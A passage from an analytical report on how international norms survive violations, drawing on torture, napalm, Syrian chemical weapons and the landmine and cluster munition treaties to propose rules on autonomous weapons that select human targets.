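Attention to a breach does little to strengthen a norm if the accused government can persuade others not to punish it. In *Smoke and Mirrors*, Morse and Pratt (2025) asked about 2,800 Americans to imagine that an unnamed country had invaded its neighbour or imprisoned members of the opposition. In the scenario, the government declined to comment, denied the act, attacked the rule or offered an excuse. Some respondents then read a rebuttal from a UN expert body. All of them said how strongly they supported punishments such as sanctions, and Morse and Pratt combined their answers into an index.

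| Response | Example from the invasion story | Willingness to punish, compared with no comment | After a UN rebuttal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | Separatists carried out the attack | Down 0.16 | Back to the level without a denial |
| Attack on the rule | Limits on force are obsolete | No significant change | No significant change |
| Excuse | Self-defence against countries that harbour terrorists | Down 0.28 | Still lower, but by less |

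Denials made people less certain that the government was guilty, and the UN could correct this with physical evidence and witnesses. Excuses made people less outraged, and a statement that the excuse was legally wrong only partly restored their willingness to punish. Foreign policy officials from nine countries, whom Morse and Pratt recruited through LinkedIn, reacted much as the American public did.

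The most effective response in the experiment closely resembles the American legal argument for targeted killing. The experiment supports the view that a government wins little sympathy by openly attacking a norm. But it also shows a danger in disputes over how a norm applies, which Deitelhoff and Zimmermann generally regard as less harmful. Such a dispute may leave the norm's validity intact while reducing the consequences of breaking it.

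Warnings about precedent can also strengthen resistance to a breach. Walter (2026), in *Public opinion on foreign policy responses to non-cooperation*, ran experiments on seven real disputes, including sanctions on Russia over its invasion of Ukraine and Turkey's obstruction of Swedish and Finnish membership of NATO. People became less willing to compromise when they read that giving in would encourage more such behaviour. The effect appeared only among people who thought the other state was behaving badly and saw further breaches as harmful. During the Brexit negotiations, for instance, many Europeans who disliked the EU wanted to accommodate Britain because this would make it easier for other countries to leave.

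The United States has since provided a closer test of unilateral precedent by withdrawing from international bodies. In December 2025, Heermann, Baute and colleagues surveyed 8,000 people in Canada, France, Germany and Japan for *Compensation or Contagion*. People might want their own governments to do more to fill the gap, or they might follow the American example and want to do less. One experiment varies an organisation's field, the loss of American money and whether other countries respond together. Another concerns the American withdrawal from the World Health Organization, and a third tests humanitarian and security arguments for foreign aid after the American cuts. The abstract gives both predictions but reports no results, so the study is not yet evidence for either.

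### Torture after 2001

Surveys measure what people say they want, but governments often do something else. The best evidence on how states behave concerns torture, which the United States had helped to outlaw before the CIA began torturing terrorism suspects in secret prisons.

McKeown (2007), in *Norm regress*, argued that Bush administration officials had revised the norm against torture by presenting torture as a necessary tool of the war on terror. In a passage quoted by Duck of Minerva, McKeown compared their efforts to the campaign against landmines, except that the officials turned a humanitarian issue into a security one. McKeown found that the norm faced a crisis of legitimacy within the United States. Most people elsewhere still accepted it, but McKeown warned that further torture by liberal states might well cause an international crisis too.

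Schmidt and Sikkink (2019), in *Breaking the Ban*, agree that American support for the norm against torture weakened, but find a more mixed picture abroad. They describe the American policy as a covert challenge to the norm's validity. Officials said publicly that the United States did not torture, while government lawyers secretly wrote that the president could authorise it. Because the ban allows no exceptions, claiming one challenges the ban's validity, even if it sounds like a dispute about a particular case.

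Schmidt and Sikkink compared torture scores for 202 countries from 1981 to 2011. The world average rose mainly during the 1980s and stayed roughly flat after 2000, which is evidence against a general collapse of the norm against torture. But 40 governments actively helped the CIA by kidnapping suspects, hosting secret prisons or torturing prisoners on its behalf. Their average score did not differ significantly from that of other countries before 2001, but afterwards they tortured more than the others, although the democracies among them did not get worse.

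Some governments cited the American example directly. When an American official complained about arrests in the Gambia in 2006, the speaker of its parliament compared them to American policy at Guantanamo Bay. Officials in the Comoros later used the American phrase "enhanced interrogation techniques" for their own treatment of detainees. A European official said that Sudan had borrowed the American concept of illegal combatants.

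These quotations show that governments found the precedent useful, but not that they would have behaved better without it. States facing bombings or insurgencies may have had their own reasons to help the CIA and to torture more, and comparing averages cannot rule this out. Schmidt and Sikkink give a good reason to doubt that closer scrutiny of the CIA's partners explains the result. Investigators concentrated on European countries, but nearly all the countries behind a jump in the scores in 2006 and 2007 were outside Europe.

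Other states defended the ban, sometimes straining their relations with Washington. Concern about what would happen to prisoners helped delay the deployment of Dutch special forces to Afghanistan by almost two and a half years. In 2009 an Italian court convicted 23 Americans in their absence of kidnapping a man in Milan and sending him to Egypt, where he was tortured. Formal objections to reservations that seemed to undermine the UN Convention against Torture had been rare before 2000, but 26 countries made them afterward. Schmidt and Sikkink think fear of prosecution was an important motive. Officials resisted most where their own courts might hold them responsible for helping the Americans.

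The breaches also led to a more precise rule. *From Norm Violations to Norm Development* (Lesch 2023) describes how the UN Committee against Torture, a body of experts, found that Israel and the United States had both violated the Convention against Torture. In 2008 the committee responded to its disputes with the two states by issuing a general comment that restated the ban on torture as absolute. Lesch argues that the bodies applying the norm influenced its development more than the powerful states disputing it.

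Applying a norm to a breach can also make the norm less clear. In 1978 the European Court of Human Rights held that five British interrogation techniques used in Northern Ireland, including hooding and sleep deprivation, were inhuman but not torture. A lower body had found that they were torture. American government lawyers cited the court's judgment in 2002 when they argued for a very narrow definition of torture.

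McKeown's fear of an international crisis has therefore not come true, but the norm was still harmed. Its text is clearer and some democracies enforce it more seriously, while several governments that worked with the CIA became more abusive. A study would need to examine both treaties and the CIA's partners to find both the resistance and the damage.

### Napalm and cluster munitions

Napalm, a jellied fuel that sticks to skin as it burns, is a better guide to emerging norms than torture. The ban on torture was already well established before the CIA broke it, but no treaty specifically restricted napalm when American forces used it in Korea in the early 1950s. According to Gruffydd-Jones's summary of Rosert's research, the suffering in Korea drew so much attention that anti-war campaigners took up the issue and kept it on their agenda after the war ended. The Vietnam War then made napalm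 notorious. American students protested against Dow Chemical, which manufactured it, and a 1972 photograph of a burned girl running down a road became one of the most famous images of the war.

In 1980 states adopted the CCW with a protocol that bans the use of incendiary weapons such as napalm against civilians and restricts their use near them. Rosert compares this with the failure to restrict cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. Both weapons cause terrible injuries, and the United States used both on a large scale in Vietnam because they were effective. Negotiators discussed both in the same talks, so the choice of forum cannot explain the difference. Rosert argues that napalm was restricted because it had received much more attention. States did not ban cluster munitions until 2008, in a treaty negotiated outside the CCW.

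Campaigners also create attention, as Rosert acknowledges, so attention is not an entirely separate cause. The process was also slow, with the protocol coming 27 years after the fighting in Korea ended. The protocol restricts incendiary weapons but does not ban them, and the United States joined it only in 2009. Even so, the stigma seems stronger than the protocol's restrictions. In 2003 the Pentagon denied using napalm in Iraq but acknowledged dropping firebombs that used a different fuel to similar effect. Officials would have had little reason to insist on the distinction if the word "napalm" had carried no stigma.

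The comparison is discouraging for human control over weapons, because outsiders can rarely observe that control. Campaigners would need documents, witnesses or access to the software to show its absence as vividly as a photograph shows a napalm burn.

### Chemical weapons in Syria

On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. Syria had accepted a 1925 ban on the use of chemical weapons but had not joined the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, which also bans possessing them. Barack Obama threatened air strikes, and Russia proposed that Syria give up its arsenal instead. Syria joined the convention within weeks. By mid-2014, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) had overseen the removal of about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals Syria had declared.

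The attacks continued after this apparent victory for the norm. Investigators found that government forces dropped chlorine on several towns from 2014 onwards and used sarin again in Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, killing more than 80 people. The United States responded with missile strikes on Syria, and struck again with Britain and France in 2018 after an attack in Douma. In late 2017 Russia vetoed an extension of the UN-backed investigation that had blamed the Syrian government.

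Members of the convention responded by strengthening its institutions. In 2018 they voted to let the OPCW identify those responsible for attacks in Syria, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights in the organisation. Judged by conduct, justification and reaction, the norm did not erode much, although states violated it repeatedly. Syria denied the attacks and never claimed a right to use chemical weapons, and other governments kept objecting.

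Syria, however, is a poor proxy for a leading state. It was weak and had few friends, so other governments could punish it at fairly little risk to themselves. Even so, Russia could shield it from action by the UN Security Council. No coalition threatened military action against the United States over torture. Attention and outrage may strengthen a norm almost regardless of who violates it, but enforcement depends much more on who the violator is.

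### Where a test on military AI would start

None of these experiments concerns military AI, and they mostly test long-established norms, such as those against racial discrimination and military aggression. An experiment on autonomous weapons would start from much less settled opinions. For *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch surveyed 9,000 people in January 2026, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were on a scale from 1 to 7. The uses ranged from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention.

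The fully autonomous system received the least support in every country, but its average score fell below the midpoint of 4 only in Britain, at 3.89. In the other eight countries, the average answer leaned towards acceptance. The question described a defensive system, so the answers probably understate opposition to a weapon that seeks out and attacks people.

Many people seem uneasy about such weapons without holding a firm norm against them. Belief that AI benefits society predicted support for the autonomous system about four times as strongly as moral opposition to lethal autonomy predicted rejection of it. People who saw greater risks in AI were also slightly more supportive of its military use, contrary to Jungherr and colleagues' expectations. They may fear falling behind countries that use it. If so, news that a rival had used an autonomous weapon could increase support for buying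 such weapons as well as for banning them.

A direct test could randomly divide people into four groups. The first would read a neutral text about military technology. The second would read a report that a leading state had used a weapon that chose and killed people without anyone approving the targets. The third would read the same report and the government's reply that an officer had been in control, and the fourth would read both of these and a UN rebuttal. Everyone would then say whether a person should have to approve each attack and whether their own army should buy the weapon. Asking both questions would show whether a breach can strengthen both support for a norm and the desire to break it.

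Such a test would need a large sample. The effect in Gruffydd-Jones's larger Chinese survey, about 0.1 on a four-point scale, corresponds to about 0.2 on a seven-point scale. If we assume that answers have a standard deviation of 1.8, a study needs about 1,270 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. With four groups, that makes about 5,100 people per country, five times as many as in the nine-country survey.

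The government's reply would probably matter most. If it said that "an officer was in control", investigators with the weapon's records could disprove the factual part of that claim. But the claim also depends on what "control" means, and Morse and Pratt's results suggest that a rebuttal would do less to counter that part. The UN body in their experiment could at least cite an existing law, which a body judging human control could not yet do.

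## Building norms that survive non-compliance

Outrage at a breach is more effective when critics can point to an agreed rule. Governments and campaigners have tried several ways to make rules last even if powerful states break them or never join them. Each counters some causes of erosion but does little about others.

### Acting before armies depend on the weapon

Governments give up a weapon more easily before they have paid for it, trained people to use it and built plans around it. An early rule also keeps the first users' habits from setting the standard for what is acceptable. A research project that Neil Renic presented at Oxford University distinguishes between rules made before a weapon's first use in battle, while it is new and rare, and after long and widespread use. Three attempts to make rules early had very different results.

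By the late 1860s inventors had made bullets that exploded when they hit a human body. Russia called a conference, and in 1868 nineteen states signed the St Petersburg Declaration, which renounced exploding projectiles lighter than 400 grams in wars among themselves. Britain had asked for the declaration to cover only those wars so that it could keep the bullets for colonial ones. In the 1890s it began making the dum-dum bullet, which expanded in the body instead of exploding, and argued that the declaration did not cover it. The government found it harder to answer the charge that the bullet violated the declaration's spirit. The Hague conference of 1899 banned expanding bullets, partly because other states expected the ban to hurt mainly Britain. Britain accepted the ban by 1907.

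The same conference banned dropping explosives from balloons, but only for five years, because delegates expected more accurate airships soon. By 1907 France, Germany and Italy had made progress with aircraft and opposed renewing the ban. Britain had refused the first ban but supported the second, since it now feared air power would threaten its navy. An Italian pilot bombed Libya from an aeroplane in 1911, and all the major belligerents bombed enemy cities in the First World War. Governments never adopted the rules for air warfare that jurists drafted in 1923, and did not agree on a full set of rules for attacks from the air until 1977.

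The drafts protected very few people before the 1977 rules, but defenders of early rule-making argue that even a failed rule gives later negotiators something to build on. The League of Nations cited the 1923 draft when it condemned the bombing of Spain and China, and a Tokyo court treated it as customary law in 1963. The argument is plausible but hard to prove, because the destruction of cities in the Second World War might have produced the 1977 rules without any earlier draft.

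The ban on blinding lasers is the best case for acting early. Sweden and Switzerland proposed it in 1986, but most governments thought such weapons were science fiction. The ICRC had no victims to point to, so in 1994 it published a pamphlet comparing lasers to the gas that had blinded soldiers in the First World War. In early 1995 manufacturers advertised two lasers that could be used against people, and governments began to take the danger seriously. The Pentagon dropped its own research programme and backed a ban on deliberate blinding, as long as it exempted accidental injuries from other lasers. States added the ban to the CCW as its fourth protocol that year.

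The CCW banned blinding laser weapons before any army had used them widely, even though it operates by consensus. Acting early helped, but it probably mattered more that no leading state thought it needed to blind soldiers on purpose. An early rule helps prevent standards from forming through routine use, but it does not restrain a leading state that wants the weapon and refuses to negotiate.

### Rules that engineers can test

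In *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation* (Lieber Institute, 2026), lawyer Natalie Nunn draws lessons for autonomous weapons from the CCW's five protocols.

| Protocol | What it does | Nunn's lesson |
|---|---|---|
| I, fragments | Bans weapons that injure mainly with fragments X-rays cannot detect | Ban one narrow feature instead of a whole class of weapons |
| II, mines | Restricts mines and booby traps | Late, partial limits on a common weapon drive supporters to another forum |
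| III, incendiary weapons | Restricts weapons "primarily designed" to burn | Loose definitions become loopholes |
| IV, blinding lasers | Bans lasers designed to blind permanently | Ban the unacceptable effect and leave other uses alone |
| V, explosive remnants | Requires states to clear unexploded weapons and share information about them | States that cannot agree on a ban can still agree on duties after the harm |

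A precise rule is harder to loosen through gradual reinterpretation, as happened with the word "imminent". A government can argue for years about what is imminent, but not about whether a shell weighs 300 grams or 500. Protocol III is easier to evade because its definition depends on what a weapon was designed to do. White phosphorus burns people severely, yet armies can keep their shells outside the definition by saying they designed them to make smoke.

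But precise norms are also hard to adapt when circumstances change, as Panke and Petersohn found. The rule on bullets survived the invention of the dum-dum because states met again and extended it, so a precise rule on software would need a body that can update it quickly. Protocol I is also weaker evidence than it seems, because no army had much use for weapons that injure with fragments X-rays can't detect.

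Nunn wants a rule on autonomous weapons to cover what a system may do, whatever its maker calls it. Such a rule would be harder to check than one about fragments, because outsiders can rarely observe human control over a weapon. Nunn would therefore require audit logs and information-sharing, modelled on Protocol V. The logs would help investigators uncover secret practices after an attack, but only if the army kept the logs honestly and handed them over.

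### Treaties without the strongest states

Supporters of a rule can also leave the consensus forum and write a treaty among themselves. They did this with anti-personnel landmines in 1997, after the CCW failed to agree on a ban, and with cluster munitions in 2008. No leading state can veto such a treaty, and the treaty can still influence states that stay out by shrinking the market for the weapon and making its use embarrassing.

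The landmine treaty had large effects on its members. Landmine Monitor (2025), the annual report of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, reports that 94 parties have destroyed their stocks, totaling more than 55 million mines. Human Rights Watch (2024) credits the treaty with reducing production and virtually ending transfers.

The United States never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, but for years it behaved much like a member. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, reports that it produced no new mines, used them in one isolated incident in Afghanistan in 2002, and led the world in paying for clearance. Bower, in *Entrapping Gulliver*, explains this by "rhetorical entrapment". Campaigners and American politicians drew officials into repeated debate about the harm mines do, and exploited the gaps between what they said and what the country did. Successive governments made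 concessions to reduce the criticism, and in 2014 the Obama administration adopted almost the whole ban. Bower's *Norms Without the Great Powers* treats this as evidence against the view that great powers avoid new rules they dislike. Some of the restraint came before the treaty, though, since the American moratorium on exporting mines dates from 1992.

That restraint has since weakened. The Biden administration sent mines to Ukraine in late 2024. In December 2025 Pete Hegseth signed a Pentagon memo that rescinded the existing landmine rules and ordered a new policy within 90 days. Abramson reports that commanders anywhere in the world may now use self-deactivating mines, which the treaty would forbid. By March 2026, according to Human Rights Watch (2026), the Pentagon was moving ahead with cluster munitions as well.

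Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice of withdrawal from the Mine Ban Treaty on 27 June 2025, followed by Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August (Human Rights Watch, 2025). Each withdrawal took effect six months later. All five countries cited the threat from Russia. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to make mines again.

| | Landmines (1997) | Cluster munitions (2008) |
|---|---|---|
| Parties in late 2026 | 162 | 112 |
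| Withdrawals | Five | Lithuania, in March 2025 |
| Use by parties | Ukraine; Thailand accuses Cambodia, which denies it | None confirmed |
| Recent use by other states | Russia, Myanmar, Iran, North Korea | Russia, Ukraine, Myanmar, Iran, Thailand |
| United States | Never joined; loosened its own limits in 2025 | Never joined; disclosed plans in 2026 to send them to Ukraine |

The figures for cluster munitions come from Human Rights Watch (2026). The landmine treaty still has 162 parties, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), but its losses are concentrated along Russia's border. Eight parties had a land border with Russia. Five have left and Ukraine says it has suspended the treaty, so only Norway and Belarus, a Russian ally, still accept it in full. Norway's decision to stay shows that fear of Russia alone does not make a state leave. Even so,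 most of the members that came to want landmines for their own defence abandoned the ban.

A treaty of this kind is a good response to leading states that refuse to negotiate, and it reduces the supply of weapons. But it does much less to stop a member that feels threatened from following its enemy's example.

### Objections on the record

Silence can count as acquiescence to a new legal claim. A government that dislikes the claim can avoid this by objecting, which is the easiest defence against the reinterpretation of existing law.

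The landmine treaty's members responded well to non-compliance in December 2025. Ukraine had announced in July that it would "suspend the operation" of the treaty during the war. Many members sympathised with Ukraine, but a right to suspend the treaty in wartime would defeat most of its purpose. Their final report therefore affirmed that the treaty does not allow suspension. It expressed only "regret" about the five withdrawals, which were legal. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this was too weak. In September 2026, the members of the cluster munition treaty condemned any use of those weapons by anyone, according to a Cambodian official quoted in Agence Kampuchea Presse's *Third Review Conference Condemns Cluster Munitions Use* (2026).

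An effective protest names the act and the rule it broke, and rejects the legal reason given for the act. Governments often leave out the last part. If they only call an operation "destabilising" or appeal for calm, another state can later use the same legal argument. A protest is also more useful if it states what would have been acceptable, because that helps to define the norm. After an attack by an autonomous weapon, for example, a foreign ministry might write that it recognises the attacker's right to self-defence, but does not accept that an officer who set the weapon's search area thereby controlled the choice of each person killed there.

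The ministry should object again if the conduct recurs, and should apply the same standard to its allies. Mexico gave a good example in February 2021, when it held a seat on the UN Security Council and called an informal meeting of Council members on self-defence against armed groups. States had been sending the Council legal claims on the subject, with hardly any public reply. Mexico had no particular enemy to embarrass, so other governments could not easily dismiss its concern as partisan.

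States cannot protest an operation that stays secret, and protest does not make a weapon less useful to the next buyer. Small states may also fear losing aid or protection if they speak out. They can reduce this risk by objecting in groups, as New Zealand and its four partners did. A persistent objector to a new customary rule exempts only itself, so a few determined governments cannot stop a permissive rule from forming among the rest, but they can make it harder to claim that the rule is general.

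### Restraint by a leading state

If a leading state's conduct encourages imitation, its restraint might too. In November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons, and the United States then destroyed its stocks. American planners thought the weapons had little tactical value, and the country already had nuclear weapons to deter attack. The decision made it easier to negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and now has nearly 190 parties.

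The worst case of cheating in modern arms control was under the Biological Weapons Convention. The Soviet Union helped write the convention and then secretly expanded its own programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. A leak of anthrax from a military plant in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people in 1979, and the government blamed tainted meat. Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth only in 1992. The convention has no inspectors, and the United States rejected a draft agreement on inspections in 2001. Yet no government openly claims a right to biological weapons, so the norm has survived even though it failed to prevent a huge secret violation.

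The pledge on anti-satellite tests is more recent. In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile, creating more than 1,500 pieces of trackable debris. In April 2022 the United States promised not to carry out destructive tests of this type. Canada, Japan, Germany, Britain, South Korea, Australia and France made the same promise within the year, and more than 30 states had done so by the end of 2023. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly endorsed the idea by 155 votes to 9, with 9 abstentions. China and Russia voted against it and India abstained. These three are the only other countries that have destroyed a satellite in this way, and none of them followed the American example.

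No state is known to have carried out such a test in the two years after the pledge, but this is weak evidence that the pledge worked. States had conducted only four in the fifteen years from 2007 to 2021. If tests happened at random at that rate, a two-year period would pass without one about 59 percent of the time.

The United States gave up fairly little with the two pledges. It had already tested its ability to hit a satellite in 2008, and it had more satellites to lose to debris than anyone else. Autonomous weapons may be much harder to give up. The anti-satellite pledge covers an act other states can see, and that feature is worth copying. Anyone with a good radar can track the debris from a violation, whereas a hidden Soviet laboratory was hard for outsiders to observe.

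A government's policy of restraint can also end when that government leaves office. American landmine policy changed direction in 2014, 2020, 2022 and 2025, mostly along party lines. A pledge discourages other states from copying non-compliance while it is in force, but it needs a treaty or domestic law to outlast the government that made it.

### Narrow agreements between rivals

Rivals that will not accept a general rule may still agree to limit one danger they both fear. On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement mattered because China had until then been reluctant to discuss nuclear weapons with the United States, and because neither leader wanted a software error to start a war. Britain, France and the United States had made a similar commitment in 2022.

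The 2024 US-China statement on human control of nuclear weapons covers only the decision to launch, not the software that detects an attack, judges its severity and presents options to a president who has only minutes to choose. It does not define control or provide a way to verify compliance, and Russia is not part of it. A year later, the United States opposed the UN resolution on AI in nuclear command.

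The best precedent for this approach is the agreement on incidents at sea that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972. It barred warships from simulating attacks on each other or manoeuvring dangerously, and naval officers from both sides met every year to review complaints. Those meetings probably did as much good as the text. The United States and China adopted comparable rules for encounters at sea and in the air in 2014, but the Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023. China objects to the American patrols themselves, so it has less interest in making them safe.

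Narrow agreements help where leading states reject broader rules. But they do not cover ordinary weapons, and the states outside them have no say in their terms.

### The sceptics' case

Sceptics argue that rules without the main military powers restrain only governments that would have behaved well anyway. Gleditsch, Hug and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for this in *International Conventions and Non-State Actors*, which examines landmine use in countries with civil conflicts where the organisation Geneva Call was asking armed groups to sign a pledge renouncing mines. Governments that had joined the treaty banning mines were more likely to refrain from using them, but this difference disappeared once the analysis accounted for the armed groups' own decisions to sign. The paper also cites critics who point out that most treaty members had no mines in stock when they joined.

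Recent events support the sceptics too. The states that left the landmine treaty were among those that most expected to fight. ABC News reports 6,929 casualties from mines and other explosive remnants in 2025, the most in five years. Legal limits on military AI may fare worse. The Hoover Institution argues that ambiguous definitions, civilian uses of the same technology, rivalry and the difficulty of verification all undermine them.

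One reply is that the study by Gleditsch and colleagues ends in 2009 and deliberately covers hard cases, in which mines were often militarily useful. It measures only mine use, so it cannot show whether the treaty reduced production and trade. It also found that armed groups that signed Geneva Call's pledge used mines less, once the analysis accounted for which groups chose to sign. The claim about empty stockpiles is difficult to reconcile with the 94 members, more than half of the total, that have reported destroying theirs, although some of those stocks may have been small.

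Myanmar and Syria, both outside the treaty, accounted for about half of the casualties in 2025. This supports the sceptics' point that the treaty does not bind the worst offenders, but it also suggests that membership matters. The record on cluster munitions is stronger. Iraq, Mali and Somalia have all fought wars as members, and no member is known to have used the weapons since 2008.

The sceptics are largely right about leading powers at war and about states that fear invasion. But they underrate how such treaties affect the supply of weapons, and how they affect conduct in the many smaller wars where no one's survival depends on a particular weapon. They also tend to assume that a weak rule will stay weak. The Hoover Institution notes that chemical weapons law became much stronger in 1993, when inspectors gained intrusive powers.

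### A ban on autonomous weapons that target people

Nunn and many governments favour a ban on weapons that select and attack people without human control. Suppose the ban read, "No weapon may select and attack people unless a person has approved an attack on those particular people." It would apply to familiar weapons as follows.

| Weapon or software | Result under the draft rule |
|---|---|
| Automatic missile defence on a ship | Allowed, because it attacks objects |
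| Radar-hunting munition | Allowed, though people beside the radar may die |
| Drone that steers itself to a soldier a pilot has marked | Allowed, because a person chose the target |
| Sentry gun in automatic mode | Banned |
| Munition that searches for vehicles | Unclear, because vehicles carry people |
| Software that lists people for an officer to approve | Allowed, even if the officer takes 20 seconds |

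Negotiators would have to decide whether the ban should cover attacks on vehicles. Covering them would protect more people, but Poland and the Baltic states expect to face Russian tanks and would probably stay out or leave in a crisis, as they did with the ban on mines. If the ban excluded vehicles, the states most exposed to attack could join without giving up the weapon they need most. An army could then claim that it was targeting trucks, so the rule would have to require armies to show that their software could tell a military truck from a bus.

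If Ukrainian reports about Russian drones are right, it may already be too late to act before a machine first chooses human targets. But no army openly defends leaving that choice to a machine, so states could still write a rule against it before the practice becomes normal.

The United States could start by publicly pledging not to field systems that select people as targets. Directive 3000.09 already excludes these systems from its exemption for supervised defences, so the pledge would turn part of an internal policy into a commitment. Allies would probably follow, as they did on satellites, which would raise the thresholds of some of the states most likely to breach second or third. China might not, but its narrow definition of a banned weapon could be the starting point for a US-China agreement, along with a promise that an operator can call off any weapon able to attack people.

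If the CCW's expert group produces nothing useful by 2028, supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate one elsewhere. It should ban transfers as well as use, because most states will buy these weapons instead of building them. Turkey, the leading supplier of armed drones, would be a more valuable member than dozens of states with no arms industry, but it would be hard to persuade because it would have to give up sales.

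Once the text existed, other governments could cite it when they protested an attack. If the attacker answered that an officer had been in control, they could ask who had approved the attack on those particular people and request the logs. They might never receive the logs, and would then have to rely on a witness, a leak or an honest investigation.

Domestic law could restrict some uses of military AI that diplomacy cannot. The landmine treaty requires its members to punish violations under their own criminal law, and a treaty on autonomous weapons could do the same. A contract that allowed "any lawful use" of an AI system would then exclude the uses banned by the treaty, without the supplier having to insist on a separate clause. In a country that did not join the treaty, the legislature would have to pass such a ban on its own initiative.
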